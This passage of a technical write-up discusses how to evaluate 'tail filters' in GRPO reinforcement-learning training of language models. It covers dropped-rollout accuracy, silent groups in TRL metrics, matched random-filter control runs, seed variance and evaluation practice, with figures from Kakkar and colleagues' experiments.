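The accuracy of the dropped rollouts matters as much as their number. NeMo RL has a filter for rollouts whose recorded probabilities look wrong, and NVIDIA reports both how many it masked and what percentage of those were correct. Checking a tail filter requires the same two figures. In the example group, the filter drops three rollouts, all correct, while half the group is correct overall, and that gap is the warning sign that a late filter would reward tails.

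Silent groups are easy to miss because TRL's `reward_std` covers the whole batch. If the model always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, `reward_std` is about 0.5, but every group is silent because its rewards are identical. `frac_reward_zero_std` gives the fraction of silent groups when rewards are scaled by group, which is the default, or not scaled at all. When the user scales rewards by the batch's standard deviation, the April code computes this metric from the batch's standard deviation too, so it would be zero in this example.

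SkyRL's developers, who maintain another training library, warn that silent groups bias the mini-batch loss even though their advantages are zero. If the loss contains only the advantage term, silent groups only dilute the average, so "bias" is a little strong, but the size of the update can still vary a lot. Kakkar and colleagues filled only 8% to 67% of their batch with mixed groups and masked the empty places. If those places counted in the denominator, a mixed group would have the same weight at every step, but the total update could differ about eightfold between steps. If they didn't count, each group in the emptiest batch would get about eight times the weight of a group in the fullest.

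Each question's difficulty should be judged by the starting model's success rate on it. The human difficulty labels on the database benchmark that Kakkar and colleagues used don't work for this, because their untrained model, without tools, scored higher on the "Challenging" questions (74.9%) than on the "Simple" ones (69.3%).

Average length should include every generated rollout, because the average over kept rollouts falls as soon as the filter starts. If the part before the commitment point gets shorter and accuracy falls with it, the likely causes are boundaries placed too early because of a lucky guess, or a filter that favours guesses.

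### Comparison runs that separate the causes

A run with a tail filter differs from plain GRPO in several ways at once. It trains on fewer rollouts, changes the advantages, shifts the mix of prompts and may change the weight of every token. Each of these comparisons isolates part of the difference:

| Comparison run | What a difference from the filtered run shows |
|---|---|
| No filter | The total effect of the recipe |
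| Random filter at the same rate | The effect of choosing rollouts by their tails |
| Length penalty, tuned to the same average length | Whether the filter does more than shorten responses |
| Same filter, different order of operations | How much depends on the group statistics |
| Same filter, constant loss denominator | How much comes from changed token weights |

The random filter is the most informative control and the easiest to get wrong. Dropping three of the example group's eight rollouts at random would remove 1.5 correct ones on average, but the tail filter removes three correct ones. The control should therefore randomly flag the same number of correct rollouts and the same number of wrong rollouts in each group as the real filter does. The advantages and silent groups are then the same, and only the choice of which rollouts are kept differs.

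In the last comparison, a new denominator changes the size of the gradient as well as the relative weights. TRL clips the gradient norm at 1.0 by default, so clipping may affect only the run with the larger gradient. Logging the norm before clipping shows whether this happened.

Single runs can't reliably detect differences of the size reported in this field. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. Using three seeds per condition reduces that to 0.8 points, which is still too large to establish a one-point gain. The filtered condition and its five comparisons would then take 18 runs, so it makes sense to use a small model. A team that can run only three conditions learns most from comparing the filter, the matched random filter and no filter.

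Evaluation should include every response, use the length limit users will have, and count truncated responses as failures. The checkpoint should be fixed in advance, and the test must be large enough. In Verma's evaluation, the ranking changed when the number of samples grew from 36 to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 independent samples and 2 points with 500.

The runs should also generate the same total number of tokens, including those the trainer discards. Kakkar and colleagues oversampled twelvefold, so comparing their method with plain GRPO by training step would hide a twelvefold difference in generation.

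An overall average can hide losses on hard problems, the ones tail filters put most at risk. When Kakkar and colleagues tested their model without its tools, training had raised overall accuracy from 69.7% to 70.1% but lowered accuracy on the "Challenging" questions from 74.9% to 72.3%. That drop is only six of 231 questions and may be due to chance, so detecting such losses requires more hard questions in the test set, scored separately.
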